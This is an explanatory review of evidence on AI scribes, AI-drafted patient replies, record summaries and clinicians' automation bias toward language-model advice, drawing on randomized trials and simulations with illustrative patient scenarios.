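Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so these figures probably understate the benefit to a regular user. On average, physicians in both groups said they saw clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally".

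*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes the other trial, in which 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin started using a scribe made by Abridge in three waves. They used it more, for a median of 71% of notes. Time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day, and the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. Work outside normal hours also seemed to fall, but that change was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded extreme values.

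Clinicians in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, which could have affected how tired they said they were. Studies with weaker designs often report larger benefits. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a 69% cut in documentation time, but the visits were simulated. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days. The review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pools the research on burnout and concludes that the certainty is limited, because the range of effects expected in a new setting still includes no benefit.

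The modest time savings from AI scribes are unlikely to account fully for changes in burnout, according to Rebecca Mishuris, chief health information officer at Mass General Brigham. The hospital group's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not. Not having to type while a patient is talking may matter more than the time saved. Researchers in Wisconsin interviewed 20 patients, who described their clinicians as more present and attentive.

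### From sound to signed note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) explains to clinicians how an AI scribe drafts a note. A microphone picks up the conversation. Speech recognition software turns the sound into a transcript and may label who said what. A language model then turns the transcript into a draft note, which the clinician reads, edits and signs. Each step relies on the output of the previous one, so the model usually can't recover anything the microphone or the transcript missed.

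A scribe that works from sound alone can't record what nobody says. If Helen's doctor presses her swollen ankles and sees a dent but doesn't mention it, the draft will leave it out. The spoken words may also be wrong before they reach the scribe. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes acted visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. Of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, one scribe repeated 8 and the other all 10. They repeated far fewer of the mistakes in interpreting the doctor's words, perhaps because they could also draw on what the doctor had originally said.

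Speech recognition causes further errors. Patients often answer a doctor's question with "mm-hm" or "uh-uh", and according to *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, Google and Amazon systems misrecognized such sounds in more than 90% of cases, usually by deleting or distorting them. Drug names are also difficult. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that the heart drug nebivolol was transcribed as the Dutch for "patient reports no fun". That error is obvious, but one that produces the name of another real drug is much harder to spot. Kuhn also cites research on home visits in which speech recognition worked less well for Black patients than for White patients.

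The software can transcribe a conversation correctly but attribute what was said to the wrong person. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant history as the patient's own. Another draft included a discussion of chemotherapy orders because a nurse had come into the room to talk about a different patient.

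When a language model writes a consultation note, it may leave out something that was said or add something that nobody said. Kuhn reports that in a simulated test of five AI scribes, omissions made up about three-quarters of all errors. Omissions are also harder to catch than additions, because the note reads well without the missing detail and the clinician has to remember it.

### How often are the drafts wrong?

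*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis in July and August 2024. The 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They assessed 356 of the drafts and rated how much harm each error could cause if nobody corrected it.

| Type of error | Share of drafts | Share with a serious error of this type |
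| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real information recorded wrongly or credited to the wrong person | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Biased content | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Two-thirds of the drafts had no quality concerns, and 19 (5.3%) had a serious error. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another incorrectly listed a patient as having diabetes, and a third left out weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious. If the sample was typical, around 400 of the pilot's drafts contained a serious error.

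The physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so the true rates may be higher. Kuhn cites a study in which 70% of drafts contained at least one error, though researchers differ in what they count as an error.

These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how good clinicians' own notes are. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five acted primary care visits. Raters who didn't know who or what had written each note scored the human notes higher in every case. The gap was widest for a patient with back pain, where The Hospitalist reports average scores of 43.8 out of 50 for the clinicians and 20.3 for the AI scribes.

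But those clinicians only had to listen and write, with no patients to see. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared scribe and clinician notes from the same outpatient appointments, and the scribe's notes scored slightly higher, 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6. They were more thorough and better organized, but a little less accurate. With only 18 pairs of notes, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that busy clinicians also leave things out.

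### One missing word

A physician interviewed for *Can the Administrative Loads of Physicians be Alleviated by AI-Facilitated Clinical Documentation?* had repeatedly seen an earlier version of DAX, an AI scribe, turn a patient's "I did not" into a statement that the patient "did". Newer versions may make this mistake less often, but losing a single word can matter a great deal.

Suppose Helen's doctor asks whether ramipril, a blood pressure drug she used to take, ever made her face swell. Helen says it only gave her a cough. The model's draft note should read "no facial swelling with ramipril", but the word "no" is missing. The note still looks like an ordinary drug history, and the doctor signs it.

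Tests later show that Helen has heart failure. A cardiologist considers sacubitril-valsartan. Doctors must not give this combination drug to anyone whose face has swollen after taking a drug like ramipril, because the swelling can return and block the airway. The cardiologist reads the note and chooses something else, so Helen misses a treatment that might have kept her out of the hospital.

Nobody is likely to notice the mistake, because it looks like caution. The cardiologist never saw the scribe's draft and has no particular reason to doubt a colleague's signed note. By then the referral letter, the pharmacy's allergy list and another hospital's records may all mention the reaction. Each copy looks like confirmation, but all of them come from the same sentence.

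A note that wrongly says a patient has no allergies can put them in immediate danger. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* includes a simulated case in which an AI scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known".

An AI scribe may also affect care without getting any fact wrong. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual visits at two Massachusetts hospital systems. Notes written with an AI scribe described more psychiatric symptoms than other notes, but the odds that the doctor made a new psychiatric diagnosis, prescribed an antidepressant or referred the patient were 17% lower than in visits without a scribe. Human scribes made no significant difference.

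The researchers matched similar visits but did not assign the scribes at random, so other differences between the visits could explain the result. They also don't know whether the patients did any worse. Doctors who write their own notes may think about a symptom again as they type it, and using a scribe would take away some of that thinking.

### What a signature shows

A clinician has to sign a note to finish it, however much of it she has read, so her signature shows that she accepted the note but not that she checked it against what happened in the consultation.

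Editing records also don't show whether physicians catch errors. In the Davis pilot, physicians left 15% of 960 notes unedited, but many of those notes may have needed no changes, since many of the assessed drafts had no quality concerns. The average share of words changed ranged from 2% for one physician to 69% for another. Even heavy editing doesn't prove careful checking, because a physician can rewrite half a note to suit her own style and still overlook a missing "no".

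Even fairly careful review would leave some errors. If doctors caught four out of five serious errors (an invented figure), about one signed note in 94 would still contain one at the Davis rate. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day would put roughly one serious error into the record each week.

The error rate in the notes that reach patients' charts is unknown. Taylor Anderson, who led an earlier study of scribe errors, told Federal Practitioner that there was no research on notes after clinicians had edited them. In *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) call the safety of scribes an urgent unanswered question and ask how patients fare when clinicians use them rather than other ways of taking notes. Trials that measure time and burnout can't show how safe scribes are for patients.

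Clinicians might learn where their scribe tends to go wrong, but Afshar and Baumann point out that the vendor can update the software without notice, which can make that knowledge out of date.

### Drafted replies to patients

An error in a drafted reply goes straight to the patient. When Helen writes to ask about ibuprofen for her knee, a model may draft a reply saying an occasional tablet is fine. If her doctor sends it, Helen may act on it that evening.

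In a 2024 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Danielle Bitterman and colleagues at Mass General Brigham had GPT-4 draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Doctors' replies became longer and more alike when they worked from the drafts, which suggests that the drafts influenced what they wrote. TechTarget reported that Bitterman still saw promise in the method for reducing clinicians' work and educating patients, provided that a clinician reviews each reply.

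In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues had primary care doctors review draft replies to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors often sent the drafts unchanged. No real patient was waiting, so they may have read less carefully than they would at work. But because the researchers had planted the errors, they knew exactly what the doctors should have caught, which they couldn't know in ordinary use.

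In practice, clinicians ignore most drafts. They used 12% to 20% of them in the early US pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, and 36% in the follow-up to one pilot, after nurses had joined. In that pilot's main phase, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. These low rates don't contradict the simulation. Clinicians who throw out rambling drafts may still miss mistakes in well-written ones, so the danger lies in drafts that seem ready to send.

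Low use also limits the benefits. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. In one pilot reviewed by Hu and colleagues, clinicians spent no less time on messages but reported a lighter task load and less exhaustion. In another, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and the same time replying, and they wrote longer replies. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system where the software drafted a reply to every message, although nobody answered 80% of them.

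In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real messages between patients and their primary care physicians. The AI drafts were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details and left out follow-up questions. For Helen, the missing question would matter most, because a safe answer about ibuprofen depends on whether she is breathless or her ankles are swollen, and she didn't mention either in her message.

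The drafts do have one clear strength, their empathetic tone. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) found that raters judged model-written replies more empathetic than physicians' in five of six direct comparisons. However, it found no randomized trials, and most of the studies compared texts outside real care. In an experiment with 1,455 people that Hu and colleagues describe, participants preferred lightly edited AI replies to ones written by doctors, although they were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved.

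### Summaries of the record

A summary of a patient's record is harder to check than a note or a reply. Helen's doctor can compare the scribe's note with her memory of the visit, and a draft reply with Helen's message. But she may be using a summary because she has no time to read the record, and if she hasn't read it, she can't notice that the summary leaves something out.

Summarizing also depends on combining information, which seems to be one of the scribes' weaker skills. In Afshar and Baumann's trial, 7,966 notes averaged 4.99 out of 5 for being easy to understand but 3.97 for combining and summarizing information, the lowest of the scores. A language model did the scoring. Each note covered a single visit, and summarizing ten years of records requires much more of the same skill.

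A simpler version of a single document can be very useful to patients. Richter and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 rewrote pathology reports in plain language. Patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.2 to 8.0 out of 10, and consultations took 70% less time. A clinician can also check a rewritten report fairly easily, because the original is short.

A summary of a long record can steer its reader even if every word is accurate. One summary of Helen's record might begin, "61-year-old woman with breathlessness on exertion, normal chest examination, little regular exercise." Another might begin, "61-year-old woman with high blood pressure, new breathlessness and swollen ankles." The same record could support both, but a doctor is more likely to think that Helen is unfit after reading the first, and to think of her heart after reading the second. The doctor would have to read the record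 itself to find out what the first summary left out, and the summary was supposed to save that reading.

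## Do clinicians follow wrong advice from a language model?

In experiments, clinicians often follow wrong advice from a language model, even after training in how such models fail. In the most detailed study, doctors whose first answer was right abandoned that answer in about a third of the cases where the model gave a wrong one. They still improved overall, because the advice helped them correct many more mistakes than it caused.

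It is hard to tell whether a clinician has followed a model's advice. If a doctor and a decision-support tool both wrongly diagnose asthma, the doctor may have deferred to the tool or made the same mistake independently. A study can distinguish the two only if it also shows what clinicians conclude without the advice.

### Biased predictions before chatbots

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, an experiment from just before chatbots became common. They tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. The AI gave predictions about these three illnesses but could not hold a conversation.

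Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). The Hospitalist reports that most of this drop was in specificity, meaning the clinicians more often diagnosed illnesses that patients didn't have.

Some participants also saw an explanation of each prediction. For the biased model, the explanations showed that it based its predictions on parts of the chest X-ray unrelated to the illness. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the model. But their accuracy with the biased model and its explanations was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the small improvement over biased predictions without explanations could have been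 due to chance.

The clinicians always did the unaided cases first, so tiredness might explain a little of the drop. It can't explain much, because the same clinicians became more accurate when they saw the standard model's predictions.

### Forty-four trained doctors

The best-known trial with a language model comes from Pakistan. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and *NEJM AI* published it in 2026.

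Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, with ordinary reference materials and optional recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for 22 of the doctors and planted serious errors in three of the six for the other 22. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
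| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Three physicians scored the doctors without knowing which group each was in. Under the scoring scheme in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, their final choice and sensible next steps. A doctor who adopted a wrong diagnosis could therefore lose points for it several times in the same case. But the results for the top diagnosis, which don't have this problem, show a similar gap.

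The averages also include three cases with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the doctors given flawed advice averaged about 62% on the other three. Some doctors never consulted the model, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been even larger.

The trial's main weakness is that no group worked without AI. Doctors given flawed advice might have scored lower because the errors misled them, or because they didn't get the good advice that the other group received. This matters to patients because only the first explanation would mean that flawed advice made doctors perform worse than they would have without AI.

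A large part of the gap could come from doctors losing the model's correct help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a separate trial in Pakistan, with similar scoring, that 58 doctors completed. Those with a language model averaged 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%. That difference of almost 29 points is larger than the drop of about 23 points calculated above for the three flawed cases. The two trials had different participants and quite different average scores, so one result can't be subtracted from the other. Still, the 14-point gap in Qazi's trial is best read as the difference between good and partly bad advice, and only as an upper estimate of the harm from the errors themselves.

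As Sánchez points out, every participant in the trial had taken the course, so the results show that training did not prevent automation bias, but they do not show whether training reduced it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave trained doctors an additional safeguard.

### Would the doctor have made the same mistake anyway?

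*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), a small Spanish study, includes the comparison that Qazi's trial lacks. In April and May 2025, 13 family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A tool built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses. The doctor could see the suggestions in 140 consultations but not in the other 120.

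The cases in this study were hard, and the tool's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations, although nobody had planted errors. When doctors could see the wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) when they couldn't see it.

Doctors often made the same mistakes as the tool even when its suggestions were hidden from them, probably because both had heard the same misleading story from the patient. A study without this comparison would have reported that doctors adopted more than half of the tool's mistakes. The adjusted difference between seeing and not seeing a wrong suggestion was 17 points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37, so the true effect could be nothing or very large.

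The tool also helped the doctors, who could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. After adjustment, at least one diagnosis was right in 75% of consultations with the tool, compared with 62% without it. The accuracy of their first diagnosis did not improve significantly. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the tool, and the unaided doctors had no reference materials, which favored the tool.

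### How often doctors changed their minds

Another way to find out what doctors would have done alone is to ask them before they see the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this with 46 doctors working in dermatology in 21 countries. Most were experienced, and 20 had finished their specialist training at least ten years earlier.

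The researchers built a system called CORA, which searches guidelines and a dermatology textbook, checks whether it has found enough, and searches again if it hasn't. A language model, here Llama-4 Scout, then answers the question and cites the passages it used. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, each doctor answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own. The doctors were not told in the invitation that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

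Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The 736 decisions break down as follows.

| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 | 215 |

These totals mix up two abilities, taking good advice and resisting bad advice. Chanda and colleagues separate them with two measures from earlier research.

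Relative AI reliance covers only the cases in which the doctor was first wrong and the model right. It is the share in which the doctor switched to the model's answer:

relative AI reliance = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

Relative self-reliance covers only the cases in which the doctor was first right and the model wrong. It is the share in which the doctor kept the right answer:

relative self-reliance = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

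An ideal user would score 100% on both measures. A doctor who always copied the model would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. Neither measure counts cases in which the doctor and the model were both wrong from the start, so they avoid the problem of shared mistakes that the Spanish study revealed.

The doctors in the study gave up a right answer to follow bad advice in 17 of 48 cases (35%) and rejected good advice in 61 of 171 (36%). The rates were similar, but the model was right far more often than it was wrong, so the doctors lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice.

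Chanda and colleagues say that the doctors' reliance was discriminating, and that automation bias would have pushed relative self-reliance close to zero. That test is too strict, because automation bias can be harmful long before it affects every decision. The doctors were clearly more willing to change a wrong answer than a right one. But those who started with the right answer probably felt surer of it, so some may have kept it out of confidence without spotting anything wrong with the advice.

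### A citation can make a wrong answer more convincing

Developers often add citations so that clinicians can check a model's answer. In the CORA study, doctors' opinions of the citations were closely related to whether they followed the advice.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the model's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor first wrong, model right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
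| Doctor first right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors almost always kept a right answer when the citations looked irrelevant, but about two-thirds gave it up when at least one citation seemed to support the model's wrong answer. These cases accounted for 15 of the 17 right answers lost to wrong advice.

An accurate citation can still mislead. Suppose a tool suggests that Helen has asthma and cites a guideline passage that lists breathlessness on exertion as a symptom. The passage is accurate, but breathlessness on exertion is just as compatible with heart failure. Chanda and colleagues argue that a source like this may be more dangerous than no source, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

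This finding complicates the case for rules such as the US decision-support exemption, which relies on clinicians to check a tool's reasoning. Linked sources are an obvious way to help them check, but many doctors in this study were misled even after looking at the sources, which they had to rate before continuing.

The study doesn't prove that the citations caused the doctors to change their minds. The researchers didn't vary the quality of the citations, and the doctors rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated the sources more favorably because the answer had already persuaded them. They had instructions to rate the sources separately from the answer, but people can't always do that. The bottom row of the table also has only 48 cases, and the confidence interval for the 35% figure runs from 17% to 53%.

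### Gains minus harms

The overall gain in the CORA study is the number of mistakes corrected, less the number of right answers lost, divided by all the decisions:

(110 − 23) / 736 = 87 / 736 = 11.8 percentage points

The doctors made almost five helpful changes for every harmful one. Relative self-reliance covers only 17 of the 23 harmful changes. By subtraction, the other six must have been on questions that CORA had answered correctly, so the doctors weren't following wrong advice when they dropped their own right answers. They may have clicked the wrong option or had second thoughts after reading the sources.

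Leaving those six aside, the effect of advice on accuracy depends on four quantities:

gain = *a* × *R* − *b* × (1 − *S*)

Here *a* is the share of cases in which the doctor is initially wrong and the model is right, and *b* is the share in which the doctor is initially right and the model is wrong. *R* is relative AI reliance and *S* is relative self-reliance. In the CORA study, *a* was 23.2% and *b* was 6.5%, which gives a gain of 12.6 points before subtracting the six unexplained changes.

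A better model makes *b* smaller, but it may also make doctors less careful, which would lower *S*. CORA's answers were wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. When the researchers ran CORA with GPT-5 on their larger set of questions, it was wrong 7% of the time, so halving the errors is realistic. The table below shows what might happen to the same 736 decisions if a better model avoided a random half of CORA's errors. The last row uses invented percentages, with doctors accepting 90% of the right advice when they are wrong but keeping only 25% of their right answers when the model is wrong.

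| Scenario | Doctor wrong, model right | Doctor right, model wrong | Mistakes corrected | Right answers lost to wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The CORA study | 171 | 48 | 110 | 17 |
| Half the model errors, same checking | 193 | 24 | 124 | 8 or 9 |
| Half the model errors, less checking | 193 | 24 | 174 | 18 |

If doctors checked the better model's advice as carefully as before, the harm would halve. If they checked less carefully, the harm would be slightly greater than with the original model, even though the better model made half as many errors. But their overall accuracy would then be about 91%, higher than in either of the other scenarios, because they would also reject good advice less often.

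So less checking can improve the average and still harm particular patients. The 18 lost answers are cases where the doctor had the right diagnosis before looking at the screen. Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on how serious those cases are, but the calculation gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a wrong choice of eczema cream.

Using a model can also make a doctor who rarely needs help less accurate overall. Suppose a specialist is right 95% of the time alone and uses a model that is wrong 12.5% of the time, with errors unrelated to hers. If she relies on it as the doctors in the CORA study did, then in 1,000 decisions she will correct about 28 mistakes but change about 42 right answers to wrong ones. A real specialist would probably reject wrong advice more often than those doctors did, but she would have to reject it much more often just to be as accurate as she is alone.

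The Spanish simulation shows a hint of this pattern. The tool raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis by 44 percentage points for the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 for the easiest quarter. However, Cusacovich and colleagues classed cases as hard or easy by how well the unaided doctors had done on them. A case on which those doctors did badly by chance would therefore count as hard and leave more room for the tool to help, which exaggerates the pattern.

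### Does doubt protect clinicians? Does experience?

Clinicians may sense that something is wrong with a recommendation and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject recommendations generated by GPT-4. Each participant saw 21 cases, 11 of them with deliberately wrong recommendations. Overall, participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%).

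Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, rating them about three-quarters of a point lower on a seven-point scale. After every case they learned whether the recommendation had been right, and they lost points for a bad decision. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations, so their doubts were often too weak to change their decisions.

These figures don't transfer directly to doctors in a consultation. Most of the participants were nurses, whose jobs may not include making such diagnoses, and they came from a paid online panel that did not verify their credentials for the researchers. The researchers did not record what participants would have decided alone, so the 50% includes people who did not know the answer and accepted the only one offered.

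Wrong AI estimates affected junior residents much more than senior ones in a study of 20 radiology residents in Türkiye. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave the residents written reports of invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 45.3% of cases when the estimate was wrong, compared with 77.3% when it was right. The accuracy of residents in their last two years hardly changed, at 89.3% with wrong estimates and 90.7% with right ones. For cancers that the AI had rated too low, the junior residents' accuracy was 48%, compared with 92% when the rating was right.

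Wrong advice can mislead senior doctors too. In the earlier mammogram experiment that Sánchez reviewed, it misled even very experienced radiologists. The wrong estimates in the Turkish study were at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones, which may have made them easy for a trained reader to spot. That study also had only ten residents at each level. A reasonable reading of both studies is that knowledge helps clinicians recognize bad advice more when the error is large than when the advice is plausible.

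### What real care would add

All of these studies used written or simulated cases, and in most of them the advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

| Study | Source of the wrong advice | Share of advice that was wrong | Comparison without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jabbour and colleagues | A deliberately biased model | Half of the AI cases used the biased model | Yes, on separate cases |
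| Qazi and colleagues | Planted errors | Half, in one group | No |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Planted errors | 52% | No |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Planted errors | Half | No |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | The tool's own errors | 38% | Yes, with the advice hidden |
| Chanda and colleagues | The system's own errors | 12.5% | Yes, each doctor's first answer |

These experiments planted errors, so they greatly overestimate how often a patient would be exposed to bad advice. They may also underestimate how readily clinicians accept each error, because people who keep seeing mistakes become suspicious. The complacency that Goddard linked to highly reliable systems is therefore more likely with a good current model than in these experiments.

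Planted errors may also differ from those a model makes on its own. Researchers decide how plausible to make a planted error. A model's own mistakes tend to occur in misleading cases, and the Spanish study suggests that these are often the cases doctors get wrong too.

The doctors in the CORA study also had to commit to an answer before they saw the model's. In a clinic, a doctor may read the suggestion while still forming an opinion, and then has no answer of her own to defend, so the 65% for relative self-reliance could be too high for that setting. But the study's doctors couldn't look anything up elsewhere, and a doctor seeing Helen in person can look at her ankles.

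*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites experiments with conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on a machine, as the usual theory predicts. The effort needed to correct a machine may have a more consistent effect. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labeling data, and they were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra work. In a clinic, disagreeing with a model may require another examination, a phone call or an explanation in the notes.

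Clinicians may check advice more carefully when they are responsible for a patient than when they are answering a vignette, where a mistake harms nobody. They also get more chances to notice a mistake, such as when a test comes back normal or an inhaler doesn't help. Some errors still seem to get through. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution had received its first negligence claims in which the use of AI was a possible factor. We can't tell from a few claims how common such errors are, or whether the clinicians would have made them without AI.

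Researchers could measure reliance in ordinary care without planting errors. They would record the doctor's first diagnosis, then the model's suggestion and the doctor's final decision, and later establish which was right. But a good model would produce few cases in which the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. If this happened in one visit in 100 (an invented figure), a study would need about 4,800 visits to collect as many of these cases as the CORA study had. It would also need a reliable final diagnosis for each patient, and in the Boston study of AMIE, tests confirmed the diagnosis in fewer than half of the cases.

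## Do clinicians with a model do better than either alone?

Clinicians usually diagnose better with a language model than without one, but the main trials have not shown that the two together do better than the model alone. In real clinics, a model improved notes and treatment plans without clearly improving patients' health.

Performance justifies keeping models in a supporting role only if a clinician with a model does better than a clinician alone and is at least as safe as the model alone. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the only relevant question for clinical practice is whether physicians do better with AI than without it. That is the right question for a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool for its doctors. But the comparison can't show whether the doctor should have the final say, because the doctor has it in both cases.

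Far fewer studies compare clinicians using a model with the model alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled the research in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone. They describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

### Two trials with the same six cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and the rest had only their usual resources. Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to their scores, but GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored well above both groups.

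The estimated benefit of access was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). As Sánchez notes, this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of these explanations.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to close the gap with a better tool. They customized GPT-4 to analyze a case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, list the differences and criticize each diagnosis. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US doctors used it on the same six cases. Twenty-seven saw the model's analysis first, and 43 answered on their own before consulting it.

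| Who answered | Goh and colleagues, median score | Everett and colleagues, mean score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with the model | 76% | 82% with the model second, 85% with it first |
| The model alone | 92% | 87% |

The published version of the later trial still gives two scores for the model alone, 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The 90% seems to be the median, which the discussion gives as 89.5%, and the 87% seems to be the mean. The doctors' scores are means, so 87% is the fairer figure to compare them with.

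The model's score alone was not significantly different from the score of the doctors who used it. But the model's score comes from only 30 answers, so the trial can't establish that the doctors with the model did as well as the model alone.

The improvement over usual resources is clearer, though its size is uncertain. The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the same 43 doctors who then consulted the model. No group reconsidered the cases without AI, so some of the 7-point gain may have come from the second look itself.

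Everett and colleagues credit the customized tool for succeeding where plain GPT-4 had failed. This is plausible, because the cases and the scoring were the same and GPT-4 did about equally well alone in both trials. But the doctors in the later trial also had more practice with generative AI, with 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial.

Doctors may also gain more when they plan treatment. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors worked through five patient-management cases. Those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer than those without it, and again did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone, according to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*.

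### Whose opinion should come first?

Overall scores differed by 3 points between doctors who saw the model's opinion first and those who saw it second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers that would most affect a patient, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 16).

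The model was very good at these six cases, so doctors who simply deferred to it would also have scored well. That makes the result a weak reason to show the model's opinion first. Everett and colleagues suspect that doctors find a model's opinion more persuasive before they have formed their own. If so, showing it first would do more harm when the model is wrong. The trial had too few such cases to measure this.

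When the model came second, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Most of the falls were by a single point.

Asking the model second causes a different problem, because the doctor's answers can influence the model. The tool was instructed to analyze the case before considering what the doctor had written, and Everett and colleagues checked whether it did in a sample of 58 cases. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's own list in 48% of cases when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had analyzed the same cases without them.

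A second opinion requested this way may therefore partly repeat the doctor's own ideas. A tool could avoid this by generating the model's answer before receiving the doctor's, then showing it to her after she gives hers.

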